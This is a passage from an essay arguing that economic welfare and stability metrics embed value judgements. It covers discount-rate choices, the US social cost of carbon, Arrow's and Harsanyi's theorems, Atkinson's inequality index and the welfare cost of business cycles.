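| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 0 | 1 | 1.35 | 5 |
| Growth per person (g) | −2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 5% |

They also asked for the lowest and highest rates that each expert would be comfortable recommending. For 77% of the experts, 2% was within this range. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58% and Nordhaus's 4.5% to 31%.

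Few of the experts used the Ramsey rule to reach their answer. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own values for δ, η and g into the formula, the mean was 3.48%, more than a percentage point above the experts' mean recommendation. The calculated rate matched the recommended rate for only 36 experts.

Uncertainty about growth explains some of the gap. It is a reason to save more as a precaution, and in the simplest case it lowers the rate by ½η(η + 1)σ², where σ measures how much growth varies from year to year. With η at 1 and σ at 3.6%, a common estimate, the reduction is only 0.13 points. σ would have to be about 11% on average to explain the answers of the experts who went below the formula. In their comments, these experts mention other reasons, such as the growing scarcity of unspoiled nature and a preference for rates that decline over time.

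The experts also disagreed about how much the discount rate should depend on ethics and how much on market returns. About 80% thought that both should affect it, with a median weight of 70% on ethics. Drupp and colleagues estimate that an expert who relied only on market returns would recommend a rate two percentage points higher than one who relied only on ethics. The weight given to market returns therefore has a large effect on the rate, and market data cannot determine what that weight should be.

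*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) found strong support for the same 2% rate among philosophers who work on discounting. The sample was only 29 people, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. Nesje and colleagues add that the apparent agreement "hides important differences" about how ethics should enter the analysis.

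If most economists and philosophers find a 2% discount rate acceptable, a finance ministry might adopt it without endorsing anyone's moral theory. That would be close to procedural neutrality, and better than letting each minister pick a rate. Such agreement also weakens premise 2, because it leaves fewer defensible settings.

However, this agreement depends on the growth forecast. Suppose two experts expect growth of 1%. One sets δ at 0 and η at 2, and the other sets both at 1, so both recommend a discount rate of 2% even though they disagree about how much future people count. If growth stops, the first expert's rate falls to 0% and the second's to 1%. A harm of 1,000,000 a century away then counts in full for the first expert, but as only 370,000 for the second.

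A ministry that wants to average the experts' views also has to know why they differ. Suppose half of them say 1% and half say 7%. If these are rival forecasts of the same interest rate, it makes sense to average the discounted harms, 370,000 and 1,150. The result is about 185,000, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%, not the 4% obtained by averaging the two rates. But if they are rival moral views, averaging them amounts to holding a vote, and somebody has to decide who can take part. Drupp and colleagues cite work by Freeman and Groom, who also worked on the survey, showing that the right way to combine answers depends on this difference.

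The choice of voters affects the discount rate. Experts based in Europe recommended 1.9% on average, and those based elsewhere recommended 2.6%. At the higher rate, a harm a century away counts about half as much as it does at the lower rate. Men gave 91% of the numerical answers, and Drupp and colleagues acknowledge that their method may under-represent developing countries. Future people could not take part, although some countries appoint officials to speak for them.

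### If there is no last generation

Setting δ to zero counts every generation equally. But if the future has no last generation, the sum of everyone's wellbeing can then be infinite whatever anyone does, and no other formula can replace it as a neutral rule.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved this in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (2003). They asked for a rule that gives every endless sequence of generations a number and satisfies two conditions:

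- *The Pareto condition*: if someone is better off and nobody is worse off, the outcome is better and so gets a higher score.
- *Anonymity*: swapping the positions of two generations leaves the score unchanged.

No such rule exists, even if each generation can only be well off or badly off. A plain sum breaks the Pareto condition because it is infinite both when every generation is well off and when all but the first are. The long-run average also breaks it, because one generation's gain doesn't change an average over infinitely many. A discounted sum satisfies the Pareto condition but breaks anonymity, because the same good life counts for more if it comes earlier.

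To prove that every other formula also fails, suppose a rule that satisfies both conditions exists.

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on, and assign one to each generation.
2. Choose any number p between 0 and 1. In sequence A(p), a generation is well off if its fraction is below p, and badly off otherwise. Sequence B(p) is the same, except that the first badly off generation is now well off. By the Pareto condition, B(p) scores higher than A(p), so there is a gap between their scores.
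3. Now choose a larger number q. Everyone who is well off in A(p) is also well off in A(q), and so are infinitely many other generations, whose fractions lie between p and q. The one extra well-off generation in B(p) might be badly off in A(q). If so, swap it in B(p) with a generation that is badly off there but well off in A(q). By anonymity, the score of B(p) stays the same. After the swap, everyone who is well off in B(p) is well off in A(q) as well, and A(q) has others besides. By the Pareto condition, A(q) scores higher than B(p).
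4. The gap for q therefore lies entirely above the gap for p. The same is true for every such pair, so there is a separate gap for each number between 0 and 1. Every gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, as Georg Cantor showed in the 19th century, so the rule cannot exist.

For p = 0.6, the first five generations in A(p) are well off, well off, badly off, well off and badly off. In B(p) the third is well off too.

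Peter Diamond had proved a related result in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965). His version did not require the ranking to be expressed in numbers, but it did require the ranking to be *continuous*, so that tiny changes in everyone's wellbeing cannot reverse it. A critic can avoid Diamond's conclusion by denying that a fair ranking must be continuous, but this does not work against Basu and Mitra's theorem, which does not assume continuity.

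There are several ways around this problem, each with a drawback. One is to rank the sequences without giving them numerical scores. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in *Equity among Generations* (1980) that a complete ranking of all endless sequences can satisfy both conditions, though by Basu and Mitra's theorem no score can represent it. William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) later showed that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly, so designers can't write one down for a decision system to use.

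An incomplete ranking is more practical. If two policies differ in their effects on only finitely many generations, a system can add up each policy's effects on those generations and choose the policy with the larger total. This rule satisfies both conditions. It can't rank some policies whose effects differ forever, such as those whose running totals keep overtaking each other, but many real decisions may not involve such policies.

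Another way is to weaken the Pareto condition, so that a score has to rise only when every generation gains by at least some fixed amount. The score can then be the wellbeing of the worst-off generation, or a long-run average, but some real improvements will not raise it. Under the long-run average, a policy that made the next ten thousand generations miserable would not lower the score if everyone after them was unaffected.

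The simplest way is to treat the future as finite. A plain sum then satisfies both conditions for everyone up to the last date. But someone has to choose that date, and people who live after it get no weight.

A sceptic may reasonably object that humanity will certainly die out at some point. This suggests letting facts set the horizon by multiplying each generation's wellbeing by the chance that it will exist. Future people then count for less only because they may never be born. Stern justified his 0.1% rate this way, and it implies almost a 10% chance of extinction within a century. A system that used a well-founded estimate of that chance would not be favouring earlier generations as such, but nobody has one. This approach also settles only δ and leaves η open.

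### The price of a tonne of carbon

The United States has changed both the discount rate and the set of people who count in its official *social cost of carbon*. This metric is the monetary value of the net harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. Federal agencies have used it to judge whether limits on emissions from cars and power plants are worth their cost. It measures harm rather than stability, but a measure of stability would also need a discount rate and a decision about who counts.

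US federal agencies began regularly putting a value on lower greenhouse gas emissions after a court sent back a fuel economy rule in 2008 because the Department of Transportation had given them no value. The court accepted that estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero", as the Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) recounts. The Obama administration then set up a working group from several agencies to produce common estimates.

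The figures in this table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

| Estimate | Discount rate | Whose harm counts | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | 2.5% | the world's | 50 (2007 prices) |
| First Trump term, 2019 | 3% | the United States' | 8 (2016 prices) |
| First Trump term, 2019 | 7% | the United States' | 1 (2016 prices) |
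| Biden, interim, 2021 | 2.5% | the world's | 89 (2020 prices) |
| EPA, 2023 | 2.5% | the world's | 140 (2020 prices) |
| EPA, 2023 | 1.5% | the world's | 380 (2020 prices) |

The Obama, Biden and 2023 figures are for emissions in 2030. The rise from $50 to $89 comes partly from inflation and partly from a 2013 update of the climate models.

The first Trump administration's estimates are close to a controlled experiment. According to EPA, they used the same models and other methods as the Obama group's, and changed only the discount rates and the geographic scope. Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated, Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) reports a worldwide figure of $51 for 2020 emissions at a 3% rate. Counting only harm inside the United States cut that figure to roughly a sixth, and raising the rate from 3% to 7% cut the result to about an eighth. The comparison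 is rough because the years and price levels differ slightly. Still, it is a very clear real case for premise 2, since officials with the same climate science got $51 or $1 depending on the discount rate and whether they counted harm abroad.

Science played a larger part in the 2023 increase. At the same starting rate of 2.5%, the figure rose from $89 to $140, mainly because EPA used newer research on the climate and the damage from climate change, although it also let the discount rate decline over time. Lowering the starting rate to 2%, EPA's central choice, raised the figure further to $230. For 2020 emissions, the central figure was $190, which EPA (2024) compared with the earlier $51.

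EPA used a version of the Ramsey formula but chose δ and η to match market interest rates, so its method was closer to Nordhaus's than to Stern's. Because market rates had fallen, the descriptive view now supports a number that once seemed to need an ethical argument. EPA's projections end in 2300. At a constant 2% discount rate, a harm in that year counts for about 0.4% as much as the same harm in 2020, so the choice of end date matters little, though it would matter a great deal without discounting.

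Supporters of counting harm worldwide argue, according to the Congressional Research Service, that harm abroad also affects Americans and that other countries may cut their emissions if the United States does. Someone who cares only about Americans could accept a worldwide figure on these grounds. Opponents doubt that other countries would respond this way, and hold that federal analysis should concern the country's own people. The first objection is factual, and better evidence could in principle resolve it, but the second is a moral claim about who counts.

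Official US guidance for regulators has changed on both the discount rate and how much weight to give effects abroad. *Circular A-4*, issued in 2003 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), recommended discount rates of 3% and 7% and a focus on domestic effects. *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the Obama administration professed to follow this guidance but rejected both the 7% rate and the domestic scope. The 2023 revision recommended 2% for long-term effects and a worldwide scope for greenhouse gases.

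The 2023 revision also let agencies give more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person, a more radical change that OMB had first proposed that April. OMB's formula divides the median income by the income of the group affected and raises the result to the power of 1.4. A dollar lost by people on half the median income therefore counts about 2.6 times as much as one lost by people on the median, and a dollar lost by people on a tenth of the median counts about 25 times as much. Economists call this *equity weighting*. The Obama administration's working group had chosen its first estimates in 2009 from studies that did not use it.

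The exponent 1.4 is a value for η, which also appears in the Ramsey rule. A government that discounts because future people will be richer has accepted that a dollar matters less to the rich. It is hard to see why the same reasoning should not apply to a banker and a farmer who are both alive today. Defenders of unweighted sums reply that taxes and benefits are a better way to help the poor, and that each regulation should aim for the largest total gain. That reply is stronger within one country than across the world, where no common tax system exists to compensate the farmer.

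In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to return to the 2003 circular. On 5 May Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, went further in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025). He told agencies that the government no longer maintains a common estimate. They were to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, to look only at domestic effects unless the law demands more, and not to put a money value on the harm.

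Clark's main reason was that the estimates are too uncertain, and that setting them against more concrete costs would mislead the public. He has a point about false precision, since EPA's figures for 2020 emissions ran from $120 to $340 depending on the discount rate alone. But he lists the choice of discount rate alongside uncertainties such as how fast the world's population will grow. Waiting for more data will resolve questions like population growth, but not how much people in 2126 should count. The reason Clark quoted for the domestic scope, to "prioritize the interests of the American people", isn't presented as neutral.

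Declining to give a number isn't neutral either, because when an agency compares costs and benefits in dollars, a harm without a dollar figure can easily count as zero, the one value the court ruled out in 2008. EPA admitted that its own report had implicitly valued many kinds of damage at zero by leaving them out. The economist Michael Greenstone, who helped introduce the metric, told Friedman of *The New York Times* that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. That contrast is too simple, because facts alone can't settle the choice between $120 and $340, but none of the rates that produce that range makes the harm zero.

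Federal policy has since moved further in the same direction. In January 2026, EPA also stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air (Mondaq, *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*, 2026). On 12 February, Trump announced that EPA was reversing its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for limiting them (Fair Observer, *Undoing the Endangerment Finding*, 2026). A new EPA rule removes part of the carbon limits on power plants, according to a notice of 1 October 2026 from GAO, the congressional watchdog (*Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*).

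The metric survives outside the federal government. In the same month, Pope (2026) reported in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* that the Virginia governor's new energy plan refers to it. A state that wants to use the metric can no longer take a current discount rate and scope from the federal government, so it has to choose them itself or use those of an earlier administration.

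## Whose welfare counts

In the 1930s many economists hoped to avoid choices like the one Virginia faces by giving only advice that does not weigh one person's welfare against another's. Most stability metrics do weigh people against each other, as the invented town's did with its population shares. If economists could rank policies without such weights, premise 3 would lose much of its support, because nobody would need a value judgement to decide how much each person counts.

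### Advice without comparisons

Earlier economists had argued that a pound does more good to a poor man than to a rich one, so moving it from the rich man to the poor man raises total satisfaction. Lionel Robbins replied in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no observation can show this. People's choices reveal what each person prefers, but not whose satisfaction is greater.

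In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), Robbins explained how he came to think that economics cannot establish that people are equally capable of satisfaction. He had read about an official in India who tried to persuade a high-caste Brahmin that everyone's happiness counts the same. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could not see how to refute him scientifically. He still thought it right in politics to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction.

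Without comparing one person's welfare with another's, economists can still use the Pareto condition, which counts a change as an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepts that this condition needs no comparisons between people but argues that questions of distribution do. Suppose a government has ten million to divide between two towns, in whole millions. The Pareto condition ranks none of the eleven ways to spend all of it above another, because switching between them always takes money from one of the towns. Most policies harm somebody, so the condition usually cannot determine whether they are improvements.

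Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to extend the Pareto criterion in 1939. On their test, a policy is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. But this gives more weight to people who can pay more. A rich household might pay 1,000 a year to be rid of large swings in its income, while a poor household might accept the same swings for 500 because it badly needs the money. A policy that shifts the swings from the rich household to the poor one passes the test even if the poor household is never paid.

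Abram Bergson (1938) and Paul Samuelson (1947) instead wrote society's welfare as a function W(u₁, …, uₙ) of everyone's welfare and let the user supply its form. In Samuelson's account, the values could belong to a benevolent despot, a complete egotist, a misanthrope or God. John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) describes Bergson's function as one "of a form freely chosen" according to a person's own value judgements. Because the values come from outside economics, Bergson and Samuelson concede premise 3 and leave economists with the role that Weber gave to science.

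### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a society could derive its ranking of policies from its members' own rankings, so that no outsider has to supply the values. Kenneth Arrow examined this idea in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). He accepted Robbins's restriction, and held, in words that *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) quotes, that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". His starting point was therefore a list of how each person ranks the alternatives, with no information about how strongly anyone feels. He looked for a rule that turns every such list into a complete and consistent ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives his conditions:

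- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any coherent rankings people may have.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how society ranks x and y depends only on how people rank x and y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single person whose strict preferences society always follows.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule satisfies all four conditions if there are at least three alternatives and a finite group of at least two people.

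Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking of goals. Suppose a committee of three must rank steady prices, steady jobs and a steady exchange rate. The first member ranks them in that order. The second prefers jobs, then the exchange rate, then prices. The third prefers the exchange rate, then prices, then jobs. Two members rank prices above jobs, two rank jobs above the exchange rate, and two rank the exchange rate above prices. These majorities form a cycle, so the goal that wins may depend on the order of the votes.

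Awarding points avoids such cycles but breaks the independence condition. Suppose each of five members gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three members rank prices first, jobs second and the exchange rate last, and the other two rank jobs first, the exchange rate second and prices last. Jobs win by 7 points to 6. If those two members now move the exchange rate to the bottom, prices win by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank prices against jobs. The same theorem applies to rules for training AI systems on many people's judgements if those rules use only rankings.

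Giving up the first condition is sometimes reasonable. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycles if every committee member has an ideal inflation rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it. The middle member's ideal rate wins. So a committee that only has to pick a number on one scale can often avoid Arrow's result. The same approach doesn't help with dividing losses among three groups, because any two groups can form a majority against the third.

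Amartya Sen found a more general solution in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). He showed that measuring how strongly each person feels does not help if the measurements cannot be compared between people. Comparisons between people do help, and different kinds of comparison lead to different rules.

| | Poor person | Rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20 | 90 |
| Policy B | 30 | 75 |

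If society can compare only gains and losses, it can determine that the rich person loses 15 and the poor person gains 10 in a switch from A to B, so A has the larger total. If it can compare only levels, it can determine that the worst-off person is better off under B. Either kind of information permits a consistent ranking without a dictator. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper on control systems that serve many users, likewise concludes that in engineering the form of the social ranking depends on both the comparisons available and the conditions the ranking has to satisfy.

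Robbins may have been too strict about comparing welfare between people. People deciding which of two children to take to hospital first compare the children's suffering, and some of those comparisons are plainly correct. Ng wants to make such comparisons more exact by using the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as a common unit, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. But it is not obvious that a person who notices finer differences should count for more. And even if society can compare both gains and levels of welfare, it still has to choose between A and B, because better facts about welfare do not settle how much priority the worst-off should have.

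### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi reached a more definite formula by adding risk. His *aggregation theorem* assumes that each person's preferences between lotteries, and society's, follow the axioms of expected utility, so that a utility function U can represent each of them. It also assumes *Pareto indifference*: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Then there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that

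W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

The main idea of the proof is short.

1. By Pareto indifference, two policies that give every person the same expected utility have the same social value. So W depends only on the list of people's utilities.
2. Toss a fair coin between two policies. Each person's expected utility is then halfway between what the two policies would give, and so is society's.
3. The same holds for coins with any bias. A function that turns every such mixture of lists into the same mixture of values has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

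According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired in various ways. If society's preferences also satisfy the Pareto condition, the weights are positive.

The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are. Suppose a flood barrier can protect either Anna's house or Ben's, and each gets a utility of 1 if it protects their house and 0 if not. With equal weights, the two plans tie. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 10 changes none of his choices, so 0 and 10 represent his preferences equally well, but equal weights now favour Ben. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each utility function is meaningful.

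One remedy, *relative utilitarianism*, scores each person's outcomes from 0 for their worst to 1 for their best. This can treat very different losses as equal. If the most Anna could lose is her home and the most Ben could lose is a shed, both losses count as 1. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that this scheme and several others differ only in the unit they use to make people's gains comparable. There are generally many valid units, and the weight each person gets depends on which one somebody picks.

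Some recent papers try to derive how much each person's welfare should count. *Quantifying Inefficiency* derives unique weights from people's preferences alone, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* adds conditions that make everyone's weight equal. These results can show what someone who favours equal weights has to accept. They do not show that facts and logic alone determine the weights, because someone who wants to prioritise the worst-off can reject one of the added conditions.

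*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities and fails if they do not. This limit matters especially for stability, because people disagree a lot about how likely a financial crisis is. Two people may both support a policy only because one is sure that a crisis will come and the other is sure that it won't, so their agreement is a weak reason for society to support it.

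### The impartial observer

Harsanyi first gave a separate argument for equal weights in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). In this argument, an observer must choose between policies knowing that they will become one of the people affected, with an equal chance of being each. The observer will take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Because the chances are equal, a rational observer gives everyone's utility the same weight and chooses the policy with the highest average utility.

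The argument reflects an important part of fairness, because an observer who may turn out to be anyone has no reason to favour a particular group. Critics have raised three main objections.

- *Caution.* Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people choosing from behind such a veil would not gamble with their whole lives. They would protect the worst position, which gives the worst-off person priority over the average.
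- *Fair chances.* If Anna and Ben would benefit equally from the only job available, giving it to Anna has the same total utility as tossing a coin. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin is better because it gives Ben a chance. A defender can answer that people who resent an unfair procedure lose utility from it, but the procedure seems unfair even if Ben never finds out.
- *The meaning of utility.* Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi's utilities represent how people choose between risks, which need not measure how well off they are. A cautious person and a bold one may enjoy the same income equally, even though different utility functions describe their choices.

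The last objection is the most serious because it also affects the aggregation theorem. If the utilities do not measure welfare, their sum is not total welfare, and the observer's choice reflects an attitude to risk as much as a concern for people. A decision system's designers could still adopt equal weights as a sensible convention, but they would have to defend that choice as a moral position.

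### A measure of inequality has values in it

The closest precedent for the argument about stability comes from research on inequality. Economists had long treated measures such as the Gini coefficient as politically neutral descriptions. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, showed that such a measure implies a social welfare function, and he proposed an index that makes the value judgement explicit. In a tribute, Aaberge and sixteen other economists (2017) credit his paper with radically changing how economists think about inequality, and add that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently put forward similar ideas.

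Atkinson's index uses the *equally distributed equivalent income*, the income that would produce the same social welfare if everybody had it. If average income is 6, and everyone having 5 would be just as good as the actual distribution, society could give up a sixth of its income in return for equality without any loss of welfare. The index is then 1/6. In general,

A = 1 − e/μ, where e = [(1/n) Σ yᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)).

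Here μ is average income, yᵢ is person i's income and ε is *inequality aversion*. A higher ε gives more weight to people with low incomes. When ε is 1, e is the geometric mean.

One group of three people has incomes of 2, 8 and 8, and another has incomes of 3, 4 and 11. Both groups average 6. With ε at 0.5, e is the square of the average square root. The first group's square roots average 2.357, so e is 5.56 and the index is 1 − 5.56/6 ≈ 0.074. With ε at 2, e is the harmonic mean, which for the first group is 3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 4, so the index is about 0.33.

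| Measure | Incomes 2, 8, 8 | Incomes 3, 4, 11 | Less unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.080 | 2, 8, 8 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.160 | 0.151 | 3, 4, 11 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 3, 4, 11 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.22 | 0.30 | 2, 8, 8 |

The order of the two groups changes when ε is about 0.78, even though the incomes stay the same. Below that value, the order depends mostly on the two people with low incomes in the second group. Above it, the poorest person in the first group, who has only 2, matters most.

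The Gini coefficient has no visible ε, but it also contains weights. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains that its welfare function is a sum of incomes weighted by rank, with more weight on lower incomes. For three people, the weights are 5/9 for the poorest, 3/9 for the middle person and 1/9 for the richest. Anyone who uses the Gini coefficient because it looks technical has therefore chosen, here, to count the poorest person's money five times as much as the richest person's.

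This disagreement has limits. If someone with 8 gives 1 to the poorest person, incomes of 2, 8 and 8 become 3, 7 and 8. The Gini coefficient and every positive ε rank 3, 7 and 8 as less unequal than both of the other distributions. As with stability metrics, value judgements settle only the rankings on which the measures disagree.

Atkinson borrowed his formula from the theory of risk, where ε is called *risk aversion*. If the numbers 2, 8 and 8 are one household's income in three successive years, the index gives the share of its average income that the household would give up to have the same income every year. The table then compares one terrible year with two rather poor ones. Economists use essentially this calculation to measure the cost of economic instability.

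### The cost of business cycles

In *Macroeconomic Priorities* (2003), Robert Lucas asked how much consumption an American would give up to remove all fluctuations around the trend. Someone with a risk aversion of 1 who consumes 103.2 in good years and 96.8 in equally frequent bad years would be just as well off with a steady amount equal to the geometric mean, √(103.2 × 96.8) ≈ 99.95. They would therefore give up about 0.05 of their average consumption of 100 to remove the fluctuations.

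Lucas derived a general formula. Let A be average consumption in a given year and let actual consumption be

c = A × e^(−σ²/2) × e^z,

where z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The middle factor keeps the average at A. Utility is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is risk aversion. The cost k is the proportional increase that would make the risky consumption as good as receiving A for certain:

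E[((1 + k)c)^(1−γ)] = A^(1−γ).

The average of e^(az) is e^(a²σ²/2), so the left side equals (1 + k)^(1−γ) × A^(1−γ) × e^(−γ(1−γ)σ²/2). Solving for k gives 1 + k = e^(γσ²/2), and for small fluctuations

k ≈ ½ × γ × σ².

The same k works in every year, so neither growth nor the discount rate affects the result. Between 1947 and 2001, the logarithm of American consumption per person had a standard deviation of 0.032 around a linear trend. With γ at 1, the cost is ½ × 0.032² ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05% of consumption. A person who spends $50,000 a year would pay about $26 a year to eliminate business cycles.

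Lucas compared this with the gains from other policies. Reducing inflation from 10% to zero is worth about 1% of income, and ending American taxes on income from capital is worth perhaps 2% to 4% of consumption. He concluded that governments had little to gain from stabilising the economy further. So a stability metric with a few settings that looked harmless supported a strong conclusion about what governments should prioritise.

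Lucas reports that using a more flexible trend lowers the standard deviation of consumption to 2.2%, which halves the estimated cost of fluctuations. Time scale matters even more. Fernando Alvarez and Urban Jermann used share and bond prices to infer what people would pay to avoid risk. They found that removing all fluctuations is worth about 30% of consumption, but removing only cycles of eight years or less is worth about 0.3%. Lucas thought monetary policy could remove at most about a third of these shorter cycles, so he put the achievable gain below 0.1%.

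He also used data from the decades after the Great Depression. Barro's *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* includes wars and depressions, and estimates that society would give up about 20% of GDP every year to eliminate disasters and about 1.5% to eliminate ordinary fluctuations. Whether a policy can prevent such disasters is a factual question, but leaving them out of the sample makes the answer seem irrelevant.

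### When a few people bear the losses

Lucas's formula uses one consumer to represent everybody, but in a recession most people keep their jobs while some lose almost all their earnings. Suppose consumption is again 3.2% above average in good years, shared equally. In bad years, an unlucky 6.4% of people lose half their consumption and the rest lose nothing, instead of everyone losing 3.2%. Total consumption follows the same path as before. With a risk aversion of 1, the average welfare loss rises more than twelvefold, from 0.05% to about 0.64% of consumption, and nearly all of it falls on the unlucky.

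Economists have built models with unequal households to estimate this effect. Lucas describes one by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, in which families differ in wealth and patience and cannot fully insure themselves against unemployment. *Revisiting the Welfare Effects of Eliminating Business Cycles* (Krusell, Mukoyama and colleagues, 2009) later distinguished short-term from long-term unemployment. The table gives the gain from removing cycles as a permanent percentage increase in consumption.

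| Group | Krusell and Smith's earlier model | Krusell and colleagues, with long-term unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Average | about 0.1% | as much as 1% |
| Poor and unemployed | 4% | around 30% for the long-term unemployed |
| Very rich | up to 2% | large gains |
| Middle | a large group loses | much smaller gains than the others |

The welfare loss from business cycles is about six hundred times as large for the long-term unemployed as for Lucas's average consumer. A planner who cares most about the worst-off would treat recessions as an emergency, while one who looks at the average might reasonably work on taxes instead. In the earlier model, removing cycles is not even a Pareto improvement, because it would leave a large group in the middle worse off. Krusell and Smith suspected that the rich gain because people save less when they have no recessions to fear, which raises interest rates.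 In the later model, removing cycles also raises inequality substantially, so a government that wants both stability and equality might have to choose between them.

Averaging gains across a group also requires choosing whether to measure them in percentages or dollars. Suppose a poor person consumes $10,000 and would gain 4%, or $400, while a rich person consumes $500,000 and would gain 2%, or $10,000. Averaging the percentages counts the poor person's gain twice as much as the rich person's, but adding the dollars counts the rich person's gain 25 times as much as the poor person's.

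Lucas replied that the larger estimates depend on how the model treats individual risks. If parents lend to their children, for instance, young workers are less exposed than some models assume. He also suggested comparing stabilisation with better social insurance, because unemployment benefits can protect people who lose their jobs even if the cycle continues. These are good points about which policy to use, but they do not make 0.05% a sound measure of how much instability harms people who have no such protection.

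The result can even depend on what "removing" fluctuations means. The economist Reiter found that the gains from a steady labour market are small if the policy holds the job-finding rate at its average, and tiny if it holds unemployment at its average. Suppose 3% of workers lose their jobs each month, and the share of unemployed people who find one alternates between long periods at 20% and at 40%. Unemployment then alternates between about 13% and 7%, averaging 10%. If the job-finding rate stays at 30%, unemployment stays at 9.1%. Steadying the job-finding rate therefore also lowers average unemployment, whereas holding unemployment at its average leaves it at 10%.

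Another approach is to ask people directly. Georgarakos, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Costly Are Business Cycle Volatility and Inflation?*, surveyed households in thirteen advanced economies in 2024. On average, people said they would permanently give up 6% of their consumption to end business cycles, more than a hundred times Lucas's figure. The average was around 8% in Korea and 3% to 4% in Belgium and the Netherlands. People with more exposed incomes said they would give up more, which suggests the answers are not random.

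It is still much easier to say in a survey that you would give up 6% than to actually give it up. Many respondents said that cutting non-essential spending would not hurt them much, and they thought most of the harm from business cycles fell on others. Their answers therefore partly reflect altruism, which makes them hard to add up. If Anna would pay to protect Ben from a recession, and Ben would pay to protect himself, adding their answers counts Ben's loss twice, but leaving out Anna's concern ignores something she wants. The survey is good evidence that people care about stability far more than Lucas's formula implies, but it does not determine how much of that concern a government should count.

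### The central bank's loss function

Central banks rarely work with anything as detailed as these models when they describe their aims. Economists usually represent a bank's preferences with this loss function:

loss = (inflation gap)² + λ × (output gap)².

The inflation gap is the distance between inflation and its target. Squaring the gaps makes one large gap count for more than several small ones that add up to the same size, and λ is the weight on output. Suppose a bank can choose between two policies after a jump in oil prices. The strict policy leaves inflation 1 point above target and output 3% below its sustainable level. The mild policy leaves inflation 2 points above target and output only 1% below. The strict policy has a loss of 1 + 9λ and the mild one a loss of 4 + λ, so the bank should choose the strict policy if λ is less than 0.375 and the mild one if it is more.

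A law can help to set the weight, but the mandate Congress gave the Federal Reserve in 1977 lists maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates without weighting them. Officials can also propose a weight. In 2012 Janet Yellen, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair, showed calculations that put equal weight on gaps in inflation and unemployment. Output typically moves about twice as much as unemployment, so this corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.25, which implies a strict policy.

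Economists can also derive λ from a model of what households want, as Michael Woodford did in *Interest and Prices* (2003). In his model, inflation does harm because firms change their prices at different times, which leads people to buy too much of some goods and too little of others. With his figures for the American economy, λ is only about 0.05. Davide Debortoli, Jinill Kim and colleagues used a richer model in *Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks* (2019) and concluded that output should count at least as much as inflation. If λ is 1, the mild policy wins by 5 to 10.

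This last disagreement is mainly about facts, such as how wages adjust, so better evidence could narrow it. That counts in favour of deriving λ from a model. But both derivations start from a household that represents everybody, so the way they count people is settled before λ appears. The output gap, for example, can be the same 1% whether everyone works slightly less or one worker in a hundred has no work.

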